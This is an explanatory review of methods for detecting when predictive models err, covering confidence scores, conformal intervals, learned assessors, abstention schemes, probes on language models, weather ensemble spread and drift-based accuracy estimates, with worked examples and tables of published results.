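Top-class probability is hard to beat at detecting errors. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, compared it with 18 other published scores and one of their own on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They tested five networks, each under 77 altered conditions. Seventy-five of these were 15 kinds of artificial damage at five levels of severity, and the other two were a set of natural photographs that are hard for classifiers and a set of artistic renditions of the objects. The table gives the area under the ROC curve for detecting errors, averaged over the 77 conditions, for three networks and some of the scores.

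| Score | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt-B | EfficientNet-B4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-class probability | 0.854 | 0.853 | 0.832 |
| Trust Score | 0.826 | 0.836 | 0.807 |
| Distance to nearest neighbours | 0.494 | 0.525 | 0.684 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.423 | 0.807 | 0.776 |
| CANARY (Shin and Kim's own) | 0.855 | 0.858 | 0.841 |

The two plain distance scores measure how far an image lies from the training data. Both did worse than guessing on one network. Their inventors designed them to detect images that don't belong to any known class, not to find misclassified images of known classes.

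Shin and Kim give a reason for the blind spots of top-class probability. Just before computing its final scores, ViT-B/16 describes each image with 768 numbers, called features. Top-class probability compresses them into one number, and small changes in all but one of the 768 directions leave it practically unchanged. CANARY is designed to recover part of the information lost in this compression. It stores the features of correctly classified training images and removes the 512 directions in which they vary most, since these largely repeat what the classifier already uses. It then measures how far a new image lies from stored images of its predicted class in the remaining directions, and combines this distance with top-class probability.

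The result did at least as well as top-class probability in 379 of the 385 conditions, but the average gain was below 0.01 for all three networks in the table. The gain was larger for networks whose own confidence ranked errors badly. This fits the theorem by Gollakota and colleagues that an assessor can beat a model's own estimate only where the model is flawed. It also means a developer can predict from clean photographs whether the extra work is worthwhile.

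Other recent work has produced similar results. *ShiftGuard* (2026) tested whether distance from the training data adds useful information to confidence on clean images. Scores based on confidence matched or beat both distance-based variants on every ranking measure. A combination of three signals could not guarantee an error rate of 5 percent with 250 calibration images. It could with 500, but it had to decline many more cases than the simpler scores did. According to the literature review in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026), careful evaluations have found that elaborate scores rarely outperform simple ones, and a benchmark on medical images under distribution shift found no score that was best in every setting. These findings extend a 2023 comparison by Jaeger and colleagues, whose protocol Shin and Kim follow.

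The ranking also stays fairly accurate under shift. For ViT-B/16, the area was 0.878 on clean photographs and averaged 0.854 on altered ones. But the error rate among unflagged answers can still rise. Suppose a warning catches 80 percent of errors and has a false-alarm rate of 20 percent. If the classifier is wrong on 10 percent of clean photographs, 2.7 percent of the unflagged answers are wrong. If damage to the photographs raises the classifier's error rate to 40 percent and the warning's two rates stay the same, 14 percent of the unflagged answers are wrong. A user who set the threshold on clean photographs would then see an error rate among unflagged answers about five times higher than expected.

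A warning score with an area under the ROC curve of 0.85 can also have low precision. If the scores of right and wrong predictions follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold with a false-alarm rate of 20 percent catches about 73 percent of the errors. When one prediction in ten is wrong, 29 percent of the flagged predictions are errors, but when one in a hundred is wrong, only 3.6 percent are.

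These benchmarks can show which of two scores ranks errors better under the tested conditions. They are weaker evidence of how the scores will perform in the next real shift, because researchers choose the conditions. In Shin and Kim's averages, artificial damage such as noise or blur counts 75 times as much as the natural photographs. A hospital that buys a new scanner may face a change that resembles none of the 77 conditions. However, Shin and Kim chose every setting of CANARY using only clean data, as a real user would have to, and also tested it on a further set of photographs that other researchers had collected independently.

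Errors made with high confidence are the most likely to go undetected. A user who accepts every answer with confidence above 95 percent also accepts the errors in that range, and raising the threshold to catch them flags many correct answers as well. CANARY catches some of these errors, when the image is unusual for its predicted class. Shin and Kim acknowledge that it cannot catch an error when the image looks in every respect like a typical member of the wrong class. The features are then no different from those of a correct answer, so detecting the error requires other information.

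### Intervals with a guaranteed coverage

A confidence score comes with no promise about the error rate. Conformal prediction reverses the order by fixing the rate of misses first and then working out how wide the forecast's interval must be. The simplest version, split conformal prediction, has four steps:

1. Set aside n past cases that played no part in training the model.
2. Record the size of the model's error on each of them.
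3. Sort these errors from smallest to largest and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the acceptable share of misses. Call it q.
4. For each new case, give the interval from the forecast minus q to the forecast plus q.

With 99 past cases and an acceptable miss rate of 10 percent, the 90th-smallest past error sets the width of the interval, because (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90. If that error was 7 degrees in a temperature forecast, every new forecast gets an interval of plus or minus 7 degrees.

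The guarantee assumes only exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the old cases and the new one is equally probable. The new error is then equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks when sorted with the 99 old errors, so it has at least a 90 percent chance of being no larger than the 90th smallest old error. The guarantee holds even for a bad model, which has large errors in step 2 and therefore gets wide intervals.

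The assumption that data are exchangeable fails in the situations that cause the most trouble. In *SafePredict*, Kocak, Ramirez and colleagues point out that errors on consecutive predictions may be correlated and that the data may change over time, so guarantees that rely on this assumption don't carry over. Suppose the errors follow a bell curve and then suddenly double in size. Intervals that covered 90 percent of outcomes now cover about 59 percent, and the drop shows up only when somebody compares the intervals with the outcomes.

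Even when the assumption holds, the basic procedure can't flag single cases, because it gives every interval the same width. To make the widths vary, one can estimate the difficulty s of each case, for instance from the disagreement within an ensemble, and divide the errors in step 2 by s before sorting them. The interval for a new case is then the forecast plus or minus q·s, and an unusually wide interval serves as a warning. The reliability of that warning depends on the estimate of difficulty, because the guarantee covers only the average over all cases.

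### Training a second model to find the errors

To build an assessor, a developer runs the base model on cases it did not see in training, labels each prediction right or wrong, and trains a second model to predict the label from the inputs and the base model's output. The developer then uses further unseen cases to set the threshold for a warning. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* points out that this works for systems that give no estimate of their own uncertainty. An assessor that receives only the inputs can run before the base model does, so a company could also use one to reject requests that its chatbot is likely to answer unsafely.

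For example, the assessor in Lahoti and colleagues' Risk Advisor consists of ten models, each built from many small decision trees and trained with a different random seed. Each model estimates the probability that the base model is wrong on a given case. Unlike in the recipe above, the ten models learn from the base model's errors on its own training data. This requires no extra data, but a flexible base model may make few errors on cases it was trained on, and those few may not resemble its errors on new cases.

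The purpose of using ten models is to separate errors that come from chance from errors that come from ignorance. Lahoti and colleagues measure uncertainty with entropy:

H(p) = −p·log₂ p − (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p)

This is 1 when the probability p is 50 percent and 0 when it is 0 or 100 percent. They calculate three quantities:

total uncertainty = H(average of the ten probabilities)

chance = average of the ten values of H

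ignorance = total uncertainty − chance

Suppose all ten models give a 50 percent probability of error. The total uncertainty is 1, all of it from chance, so the ignorance part is 0. If five models instead give 10 percent and the other five 90 percent, the average is still 50 percent and the total is still 1. But each model's prediction is fairly certain, with an entropy of 0.47, so the chance part is 0.47 and the ignorance part is 0.53. The training data probably included few cases like this one.

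Each diagnosis suggests a different remedy. If the outcome is largely chance, more data of the same kind won't help, and the system should decline to answer or pass the case to a person. If the training data are sparse, the developer should collect more. If the assessor confidently predicts an error, the base model has a systematic flaw, and a richer model may correct it. Lahoti and colleagues illustrate all three with artificial data. In one example, the base model draws a straight line between two classes that form concentric circles, and the assessor marks the areas where the line is wrong. In another, the ignorance part is highest for a cluster of test points that has no counterpart in the training data.

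Lahoti and colleagues rank predictions by a risk score, the sum of the average probability of error and the total uncertainty. The total gives equal weight to uncertainty from chance and from ignorance and depends only on the average probability of error, so the split between the two does not affect the ranking. The score rises with the average probability of error up to two-thirds and then falls, so a prediction with a 99 percent probability of being wrong scores 1.07, lower than the 1.37 of a prediction with a 40 percent probability. This matters little if the assessor rarely gives such high probabilities, but when it does, the most important warnings can rank too low.

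The tests on real data covered nine datasets and six kinds of base model. The comparison included Trust Score, which measures whether a case lies closer to training examples of the predicted class than to those of another class. The table averages the published areas under the ROC curve over four kinds of base model: logistic regression, a small neural network, a random forest and a support vector machine.

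| Data | Base model's own score | Trust Score | Risk Advisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income from census records | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.83 |
| Passing the bar exam | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Income, trained on men only | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| Bar exam, trained on white candidates only | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Heart disease, trained on patients from Cleveland | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| Wine quality, trained on white and tested on red | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.73 |

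Leaving women or black candidates out of the training data hardly changed the results, but the shift was only partial because the test sets still contained men and white candidates. When the base models were trained on white wine and tested on red, or trained on patients from Cleveland and tested on patients from other countries, Risk Advisor's area under the curve fell to about 0.73 to 0.75. On average, it still beat the base models' own confidence scores. The largest improvement was on the neural network for wine, where the network's own confidence scored 0.57, barely better than guessing, and Risk Advisor scored 0.75.

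The assessor added little on images, where the networks' own confidence was already good. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, its area was 0.80, against 0.78 for the networks' confidence, and both reached 0.98 on handwritten digits. The assessor beat the random forest's own score in five of six tests, for instance by 0.87 to 0.75 on the census data. That comparison may overstate the assessor's advantage, because the forest's score was a special measure of uncertainty rather than its top-class probability.

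### Refusing to answer when the record is bad

SafePredict, the method of Kocak and colleagues, holds the error rate among its answers near a target without assuming anything about the data. It imagines two advisers. One is the base model, and the other refuses every case and pays a small fixed penalty ε each time, equal to the target error rate. At each step the system follows the base model with probability w and otherwise refuses. Once the true answer is known, it updates the probability:

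new w = w·exp(−η·loss) / [w·exp(−η·loss) + (1 − w)·exp(−η·ε)]

The loss is 1 if the base model was wrong and 0 if it was right, and the learning rate η sets how quickly the probability changes. With a target of 5 percent and a learning rate of 0.2, an error lowers a probability of 50 percent to about 45 percent, while a correct answer raises it to 50.25 percent. Nineteen correct answers therefore offset one error, the ratio for a base model that errs exactly 5 percent of the time. The system moves toward refusing everything if the base model errs more often than that, and toward answering everything if it errs less often.

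Kocak and colleagues prove that the error rate among the predictions the system issues approaches the target or stays below it as those predictions accumulate, even if an adversary chooses the data. This guarantee is much stronger than the one conformal prediction gives when conditions change. However, the system must learn the true outcome after every prediction, including those it refused to issue. A weather service can do this the next day, but a bank that declines a loan never finds out whether the applicant would have repaid it.

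The guarantee also applies only to the long run, not to any particular case. The update uses only past losses, so an easy case and a hard one that arrive at the same moment have the same chance of refusal. The method also doesn't help against a single large error that comes without smaller ones before it. A system that follows the base model with a probability of 99 percent needs 25 consecutive errors, at the same learning rate, before it refuses more often than it answers. Kocak and colleagues report that combining SafePredict with a confidence score can reduce the number of refusals, because the score identifies the doubtful cases and SafePredict controls the overall error rate. On its own, SafePredict in effect detects periods when the base model performs badly, a task also studied in work on estimating accuracy for whole datasets.

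### Signs of error in language models

A language model such as GPT-4o writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so there is no single top-class probability for the whole answer. One alternative is to ask the model how sure it is, but *LLM Microscope* (2025) found that the resulting estimates are poorly calibrated and of little use. Poor calibration alone would not make them useless, since estimates that are always too high could still be lower for wrong answers than for right ones.

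Another method is to ask a model the same question many times and count how often the answers agree. Models usually choose each word partly at random, so repeated answers can differ. If nine answers out of ten name the same city, that answer is probably more reliable than if the ten name six different cities. For a one-word answer, this mostly estimates a probability that the model has already computed. It can add more information when an answer can be worded many ways, because then no single wording has a high probability, even if they all mean the same thing. But it multiplies the computation by the number of repetitions, and it misses any error that the model makes every time, such as a false date it has learned.

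A probe is a small classifier trained to predict, from a model's activations (the numbers that pass between its layers), whether the model's answer will be right. In *LLM Microscope*, probes predicted correctness with about 75 percent accuracy using only the activations at the first token of the answer. Such accuracy figures need a baseline, because if a model is right 75 percent of the time, always predicting success is also 75 percent accurate.

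*Knowing Before Saying* (2025) avoided this problem by using sets of questions of which the model got exactly half right. Its probes read the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small model from Meta, before it began writing its reasoning. They predicted whether the model would answer correctly with 60.0 to 76.4 percent accuracy, depending on the questions, where guessing would give 50. The best result came on olympiad problems, where BERT, an older language model that saw only the text of the question, reached 69.1 percent. Recognising hard questions was therefore enough to get most of the probe's advantage over guessing, and the activations added about 7 points.

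The balanced design also makes the warnings look more useful than they would be in practice. If one answer in ten were wrong, a probe that is right 76.4 percent of the time on both successes and failures would give warnings that were correct only about 26 percent of the time. The probe's performance also varies widely between sets of questions, so a user with a new kind of question cannot know how well it will work.

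### Predicting failure from the question

If hard questions cause most errors, one can try to measure the difficulty directly. For some tasks a single feature goes a long way. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, studied repetitive tasks such as adding long numbers or reversing a list, with about 200,000 prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1. They assume that small errors in the model's attention mechanism, which selects the relevant parts of the text, add up as the task gets longer until they cross a threshold and produce a wrong token. From this they derive a formula for accuracy with two adjustable numbers: a noise rate r, and the number q of directions in which an error can plausibly go. For q = 2 it reduces to

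accuracy = 1 − exp(−1 / (r·c²))

where c is the length of the task. With an invented noise rate of 0.0001, accuracy is 98 percent at a length of 50, 63 percent at 100 and 22 percent at 200. A model can therefore look almost perfect on short lists and fail on most lists four times as long.

The formula fitted the results well for most tasks, with some systematic deviations and one complete failure. A user can use it to predict, before asking, that the model will probably get a list of 200 items wrong. But it assigns the same probability to every list of the same length, so it cannot predict which of two 100-item lists the model will get wrong.

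For ordinary questions, length is not enough. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) introduces ADeLe, a method that describes each question by 18 demands, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of natural science, and how unusual the question is. Most are rated from 0 to 5 or above. A nineteenth number records how hard the answer is to guess. GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, and its ratings agreed closely with the consensus of five people (0.86 on average, where 1 is full agreement). *Nature* published the work in 2026, according to AlphaGalileo's *ADeLe predicts the success of AI*, but the figures here are from the preprint.

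The scales used to rate questions can also be used to rate language models. A model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time, on questions whose other demands are no higher. Llama-3.1-405B, for example, has an ability of 4.3 in natural science. Unlike an average score, this number doesn't fall when hard questions are added to the benchmark.

For each of 15 language models, Zhou and colleagues then trained an assessor, a random forest that receives only the 19 numbers and predicts whether the model will answer correctly. The three test conditions, from easiest to hardest, used questions from the same tasks as the training questions, from tasks held out of training, and from whole benchmarks held out of training. The table gives the assessors' area under the ROC curve for some of the stronger models.

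| Language model | Share of questions right | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71% | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 68% | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| OpenAI o1-mini | 77% | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.73 |
| OpenAI o1 | 84% | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| DeepSeek-R1-distilled Qwen 32B | 75% | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Average of all 15, weighted by accuracy | | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |

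The 19 numbers predict errors almost as well on new tasks as on familiar ones, but less well on new benchmarks, especially for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Other assessors got worse by more. One that Zhou and colleagues built by training Llama-3.1-8B on the text of the questions matched the 19 numbers on familiar tasks, with an average area of 0.84, but fell to 0.69 on new benchmarks. Another, which used a standard numerical summary of the words, fell from 0.81 to 0.48. For GPT-4o it reached only 0.40, so it tended to rank correct answers as more doubtful than wrong ones. It had presumably learned which words went with failure in the old benchmarks, and those associations didn't hold in the new ones. A developer who tested it only on familiar tasks would have seen an area of 0.85 for GPT-4o and had no reason to distrust it.

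The weaker signal on new benchmarks means that the assessor catches fewer of o1's errors. If the scores of right and wrong answers again follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold with a 20 percent false-alarm rate catches about 74 percent of o1's errors on familiar tasks and about 48 percent on new benchmarks. At o1's overall error rate of 16 percent, about 41 percent of the flagged answers are wrong on familiar tasks and about 31 percent on new benchmarks. The lower figures are still enough to direct a capable reviewer to the answers most worth checking.

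Zhou and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to the data. Their benchmarks cover the possible combinations of demands unevenly and contain few questions hard enough that the best models get them wrong. Better questions could reduce both problems, but the second gets harder to solve as models improve, because an assessor has to learn from failures and stronger models produce fewer of them on the available questions. Even on new benchmarks, though, the assessor's predicted probabilities stayed close to the observed frequencies, with an average gap of about 4 percentage points.

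## Tests of warnings for a whole period

When conditions change, a warning about the whole period is more useful than flags on single cases, but it has to come before the outcomes are known. Weather forecasters have tried longest to give such warnings, and they are unusually well placed to do so because they issue forecasts every day and soon learn the outcomes.

### Forecasting the skill of a weather forecast

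In the 1980s the Dutch meteorologist Henk Tennekes said that "no forecast is complete without a forecast of the forecast skill", according to *The ECMWF Ensemble Prediction System* (2018), a history of forecasting at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). To do this, forecasters settled on an ensemble, which in this field means many runs of one model. The model calculates tomorrow's atmosphere from an estimate of today's, and that estimate always contains small errors. Some weather patterns amplify these errors quickly, and others hardly at all. Forecasters therefore run the model perhaps 50 times from slightly different starting states.

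If five runs give 18, 19, 20, 21 and 22 degrees for tomorrow, their mean is 20 and their standard deviation, called the spread, is 1.6. If they give 12, 16, 20, 24 and 28, the mean is still 20 but the spread is 6.3, so the forecast of 20 degrees deserves less trust. *The relationship between spread and skill in the operational NCEP ensemble forecasts*, a review by the US weather agency NOAA, contrasts this changing spread with statistical models that assume the same uncertainty every day.

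Forecasters usually check an ensemble by comparing averages. *GenCast* (2023), which introduced an AI weather model of that name, uses the ratio

√((M + 1) / M) × typical spread / typical error of the mean forecast

where M is the number of runs and both typical values are root-mean-square averages. A ratio near 1 suggests that the spread is about right, and a lower one that the runs are too close together. But an ensemble could pass this test with the same spread every day, in which case it would never warn of anything. A useful ensemble must also have a wider spread on the days with larger errors.

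That relation is weaker than one might expect, even for a perfect ensemble. The spread gives the width of the distribution from which the day's error comes, but the error itself is a single draw, so a forecast with a wide spread may still turn out almost exactly right. Grimit and Mass, in *Forecasting Mesoscale Uncertainty*, show that the correlation between spread and the size of the error can't exceed √(2/π), or about 0.8. How close it comes depends on how much the spread varies from day to day. If β is the standard deviation of the logarithm of the spread, and errors follow a bell curve, the correlation for a perfect ensemble is

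√(2/π) × √[(1 − exp(−β²)) / (1 − (2/π)·exp(−β²))]

Grimit and Mass put β at 0.3 to 0.5 for real ensembles, which gives a correlation of only 0.36 to 0.53. They report that published correlations generally don't exceed 0.6 to 0.7.

Even a modest correlation can support a good warning on some days. If β is 0.5 and a large error is defined as one more than twice the median spread, a perfect ensemble has a 4.6 percent chance of a large error on a day with the median spread. The chance is 29 percent when the spread is wider than on nine in ten other days, and about 1 in 7,000 when it is narrower than on nine in ten. Large errors are therefore very unlikely when the spread is narrow, but a warning based on a wide spread is usually false. Whitaker and Loughe (1998), in *The relationship between ensemble spread and ensemble mean skill*, likewise conclude that spread is most useful when it is very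 large or very small for the location.

The ensemble helps less on ordinary days. Grimit and Mass simulated 10,000 forecasts from a perfect ensemble of 50 runs and used each day's ensemble to predict the distribution of that day's error. These predictions were only 6 percent better on a standard score than the historical distribution of errors.

### Why forecasts still fail without warning

*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) examined how well ECMWF's physics-based ensemble forecast temperatures over land in 2022. The ensemble was overconfident, mainly on the warm side. Its ratio of spread to error was only 0.65 to 0.7 at short lead times and rose to about 0.88 for forecasts five days ahead. For London at midday on 19 July 2022, during a heatwave, every run started three and a half days earlier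 gave a temperature below the one that occurred.

The runs can all produce similar wrong forecasts because they share a model. Starting them from different states shows how sensitive the forecast is to errors in those states. But if the model's equations make every hot afternoon two degrees too cool, all 50 runs will be too cool by a similar amount, and their spread will not show this error.

Ensemble size also matters, because a few runs give only an imprecise estimate of the true spread. *Ensemble size effects on conditional reliability estimates* (2026) tested this on ECMWF's sub-seasonal forecasts, which look further ahead than ordinary weather forecasts. Across about 85 percent of the area, the relation between spread and error did not differ significantly from what a perfect ensemble of the same size would produce. Much of the relation's apparent weakness in that area may therefore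 come from the small number of runs.

Forecasters can use statistics from past errors to correct an ensemble's average spread, but the correction may discard some of the spread's warning of large errors. *Assessing the ensemble spread-error relationship* (2014) found, in forecasts of temperature in the western United States and of the flow of the Brahmaputra River, that such processing could make an ensemble's spread as reliable as a perfect ensemble's, but might lose some of the information in its day-to-day changes.

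A correct warning that a forecast is doubtful may not tell people what danger to prepare for. The forecast before the storm of October 1987, which brought hurricane-force gusts to the south of England, was for a fairly calm day. *The ECMWF Ensemble Prediction System* argues that a warning of a probable large error would not have told anyone that a storm was possible. But some runs of a reliable ensemble would have contained the storm. An ensemble gives the possible outcomes and their spread, so its users can prepare for a particular danger as well as distrust the main forecast.

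### AI models and unprecedented weather

AI weather models learn from several decades of past weather instead of solving physical equations, so one might expect them to fail without warning when the weather goes beyond what those decades contain. Early tests supported this. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) summarises the first global assessment, by Zhang and colleagues, in which three AI models underestimated both how often heat, cold and wind would break local records and by how much. The underestimates were larger when records were broken by wider margins.

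But those models gave only a single forecast, trained to match the average of the possible outcomes. Such a forecast looks too low if it is judged only on the days that turned out hottest. If the temperature after a forecast of 35 degrees can be anywhere from 31 to 39, the forecast will be more than 3 degrees too low on every day above 38, even though it was the best single forecast available. A model's ability to warn of a record depends on the probability it gives to one in advance, and estimating that probability requires an ensemble.

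Wessel and colleagues tested two AI ensembles, GenCast and its successor WeatherNext 2, on heat records in 2022. A record was any temperature above the 1979–2017 maximum for that place, month and hour. The table includes the physics-based ensemble both raw and after a standard statistical correction.

| Ensemble | Records above every run | Records that occurred per 100 forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Physics-based, raw | 39–45% | 148 |
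| Physics-based, corrected | 9–16% | 72 |
| GenCast | 11–21% | 94–96 |
| WeatherNext 2 | 9–17% | 97 |

The ranges for missed records cover different lead times, and the last column applies to forecasts three days ahead. The raw physics-based ensemble gave too little warning of records. The corrected version caught most of the records the raw one had missed, but it implied too many. Both AI ensembles implied close to the right number. Their spread also about matched the size of their errors, whether it was narrow or wide, except that GenCast's errors were somewhat larger than its spread indicated when the spread was wide. This is direct evidence that an AI model's spread can indicate when its errors are likely to be large, at least for temperature.

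Van Velthoven and colleagues compared forecasts from four AI ensembles with those from the physics-based ensemble, two to ten days ahead. The AI ensembles forecast heat and cold records better at almost every lead time and record-breaking margin. Their advantage for heat grew as the margin widened, but their advantage for wind shrank at wide margins and at longer lead times. Van Velthoven and colleagues also found that the physics-based ensemble forecast too many extreme heat records, whereas Wessel and colleagues found that it forecast too few records. The two teams used different baseline periods and grids, but the main difference was which reconstruction of the weather they treated as the truth. Van Velthoven and colleagues show that changing the reconstruction alone can reverse a ranking of models.

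Both studies cover a single year, and many of that year's records belong to the same heatwaves, so there are far fewer independent events than records. A local record may also fall within the range of the model's training data, which includes other places. For example, a temperature that is unprecedented in London may be ordinary in Madrid.

Storms are a harder test. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) ran AI ensembles on 178 tropical cyclones with winds of at least 64 knots. For about 90 percent of the 2025 storms that they could score, WeatherNext 2 gave the observed positions a higher probability than the physics-based ensemble did. It also predicted the location of the strongest winds more accurately. But both WeatherNext 2 and GenCast underestimated the strength of those winds at short and intermediate lead times, and their ensembles still had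 calibration errors.

All the storms in that test occurred, so the test could not measure false alarms. The position scores also count only runs in which the tracking program found the storm. In 2025 it found the storm in 79 percent of WeatherNext 2's runs and 66 percent of the physics-based runs, averaged over storms. Chalumeau and colleagues also cite a separate benchmark in which an American physics-based ensemble beat the AI ensembles at forecasting cyclone tracks. Most of the storms in their own test were severe but not unprecedented, so it remains unclear how well these systems would warn of a cyclone stronger than any in their training data.

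### Comparing new inputs with old ones

Most predictive models have no physical system to run 50 times. A drift detector instead compares new inputs with those on which developers tested the model. For one variable, such as the brightness of a photograph, it can use the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance. This is the largest gap, across all brightness levels, between the share of old photographs darker than that level and the share of new ones. If 30 percent of the old photographs and 55 percent of the new ones are darker than some level, and the gap is smaller at every other level, the distance is 0.25.

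A classifier can detect changes in many variables at once. In *Learning Prediction Intervals for Model Performance*, Elder, Arnold and colleagues (2021) train a random forest to tell whether a case comes from the old data or the new. If there are equal numbers of each and nothing has changed, it will be right about half the time. If it is right 95 percent of the time, the new inputs differ clearly from the old.

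A detector of this kind measures change, which may or may not cause errors. A new camera might give every photograph a blue border that a melanoma model ignores. A small rise in the share of a rare type of mole could cause many wrong diagnoses while barely altering the overall distribution. More data lets the detector pick up smaller changes but doesn't show whether they cause errors. With 1,000 old and 1,000 new photographs, a distance of about 0.06 is statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level, but with 100,000 of each, 0.006 is enough. A system that processes many photographs may therefore have statistically significant drift every week without losing accuracy.

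### Estimating accuracy without outcomes

Estimating the model's accuracy on the new cases directly would be more useful. The simplest estimate is the model's average confidence on those cases. If that average falls from 90 to 80 percent, so does the estimated accuracy. This method fails when the model stays confident on unfamiliar inputs, as neural networks often do.

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, propose average thresholded confidence, which has three steps:

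1. Run the model on past cases with known outcomes and measure its error rate.
2. Choose a confidence threshold such that the share of those cases below it equals the error rate.
3. Run the model on the new cases. The share below the same threshold is the estimated error rate.

If the model was wrong on 100 of 1,000 past cases, the threshold is the level that 100 of those cases fall below, say 62 percent. If 2,300 of the next 10,000 cases fall below 62 percent, the estimated error rate is 23 percent. The method works as long as the number of cases below the threshold continues to match the number of errors, even if they are not the same cases.

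Another way to estimate the error rate is to train two models on the same data from different random starts and use the share of new cases on which they disagree. This doubles the computation needed for training, and it misses cases where both models give the same wrong answer.

Garg and colleagues tested these estimates on image and text classifiers, using the true outcomes only to check the estimates. The table shows the average gap, in percentage points, between estimated and true accuracy. The last column shows results for a version of the threshold method that uses the entropy of all the class probabilities instead of only the highest probability.

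| Change in the data | Average confidence | Disagreement | Thresholded confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, natural changes | 6.0 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| Amazon reviews, natural changes | 2.4 | 17.9 | 1.6 |
| Digits from other collections | 14.8 | 24.4 | 3.5 |
| Living things, familiar subtypes | 10.5 | 9.9 | 4.2 |
| Living things, new subtypes | 26.1 | 23.5 | 11.4 |
| Objects, new subtypes | 29.9 | 29.6 | 18.3 |

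Thresholded confidence was the most accurate in every row, but it did much worse with new subtypes, such as when the dogs in the training data were terriers and the dogs seen in use are poodles. Disagreement did badly on the Amazon reviews, perhaps because both models started from the same pre-trained language model and kept its mistakes. An average gap of 11 points is tolerable for noticing that accuracy has fallen from 90 to 50 percent, but too large for someone who must stop using the model whenever accuracy falls below 85 percent.

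Using data from earlier shifts reduced the problem but did not remove it. On the living things, Garg and colleagues corrected another estimate, based on the drop in average confidence, using shifts with familiar subtypes and known outcomes. The correction reduced the average gap on new subtypes from 24.4 to 13.3 points. Thresholded confidence had a gap of 10.2 points without any such correction.

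These estimates would be safer to use with a margin of error. In a method by Elder and colleagues, an assessor estimates the probability that the base model is right about each new case, and the average of these probabilities is the estimated accuracy. A third model provides the margin by predicting how far off that estimate is likely to be. Elder and colleagues train it on other datasets, where they simulate many degrees of drift and record the assessor's errors. Its inputs describe the new batch in general terms, such as how easily a classifier can tell it from the old data, so what the model learns from data on bank customers can apply to data on phishing websites.

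To simulate drift, they split a dataset on one variable and change the mix. For example, 90 percent of the customers in the training data might be under 40, compared with 10 percent of those the model is later used on. They worked with 15 public datasets in table form and treated each in turn as the new one. Their score penalises an interval for being too narrow or too wide, and the user can set how much each counts. If too narrow counts nine times as much as too wide, and an estimate is off by 8 points, an interval of plus or minus 5 gets a penalty of 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, while one of plus or minus 11 gets 0.1 × 3 = 0.3.

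Averaged over a range of such proportions, the third model's intervals had a penalty of 1.33 in the harsher simulations, compared with 2.41 for a conventional standard error. Much of that improvement came from fitting the intervals to simulated drift, since an interval of constant width chosen from the same simulations had a penalty of 1.83. In milder and more realistic simulations, the penalties were 0.97 for the third model and 1.16 for the constant interval. Of the inputs tested on their own, those from the drift detectors helped the third model most. A drift detector is therefore useful for judging how far to trust an accuracy estimate, even though it cannot replace one. All these simulations changed the mix of cases but not the relation between inputs and outcomes.

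### Two worlds with the same inputs

That omission matters because no method can estimate accuracy from inputs alone in every situation. Suppose a model gets 90 percent of its yes-or-no predictions right. In one possible future, nothing changes. In another, the same cases arrive but every outcome is reversed, so the model is right only 10 percent of the time. The inputs, predictions and confidence scores are identical in both futures, so any estimator that uses only these must return the same number in both. If it returns 90 percent, it is off by 80 points in the second future. An estimate of 50 percent is off by 40 points in both, and any other estimate is off by more than 40 points in one of them.

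Real relations rarely reverse completely, but the problem also arises in ordinary changes. Suppose half of a clinic's patients have a certain disease. Ninety percent of the ill patients cough and 30 percent of the healthy ones do, and a model diagnoses the disease in everyone who coughs. It is right for 80 percent of patients. Next month the share who cough rises from 60 to 84 percent, and there are two possible explanations:

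| Reason for the change | Share of coughing patients who are ill | Model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| More people with coughs visit the clinic, but a cough means what it did before | 75% | 77% |
| The disease has spread, but ill and healthy people cough as often as before | 96% | 88% |

The model's accuracy has either fallen or risen, and we can't tell which from the coughs. Garg and colleagues prove more generally that, without further assumptions about the model, we can work out its accuracy on new cases only if the old data, the new inputs and our assumptions about the change together determine the new relation between inputs and outcomes. Anyone who knew that relation could also build the best possible model for the new cases. An estimator that is right under one assumption about the change will be wrong under another.

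The good results on photographs are consistent with this, because the relation between image and label hardly changed in those tests. A blurred photograph of a dog, for example, still shows a dog. The relation between borrowers' or voters' characteristics and their behaviour is much less stable, so good results on photographs are weak evidence that the same estimator will work for them.

A few outcomes can distinguish between explanations that fit the inputs equally well, however many inputs there are. If the clinic tests 40 of its coughing patients, it should find about 30 ill under the first explanation and about 38 under the second. The result would usually show which explanation is closer to the truth, though the clinic has to wait for it.

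### Reacting once errors appear

Methods that use outcomes can detect any change that affects the errors, including a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes. Giacomini and Rossi (2009) developed a test for forecast breakdown that compares a model's losses in use with its average loss on the data used to fit it. The difference is called the "surprise loss". If the average surprise loss over recent forecasts is too far above zero to be due to chance, the model has broken down.

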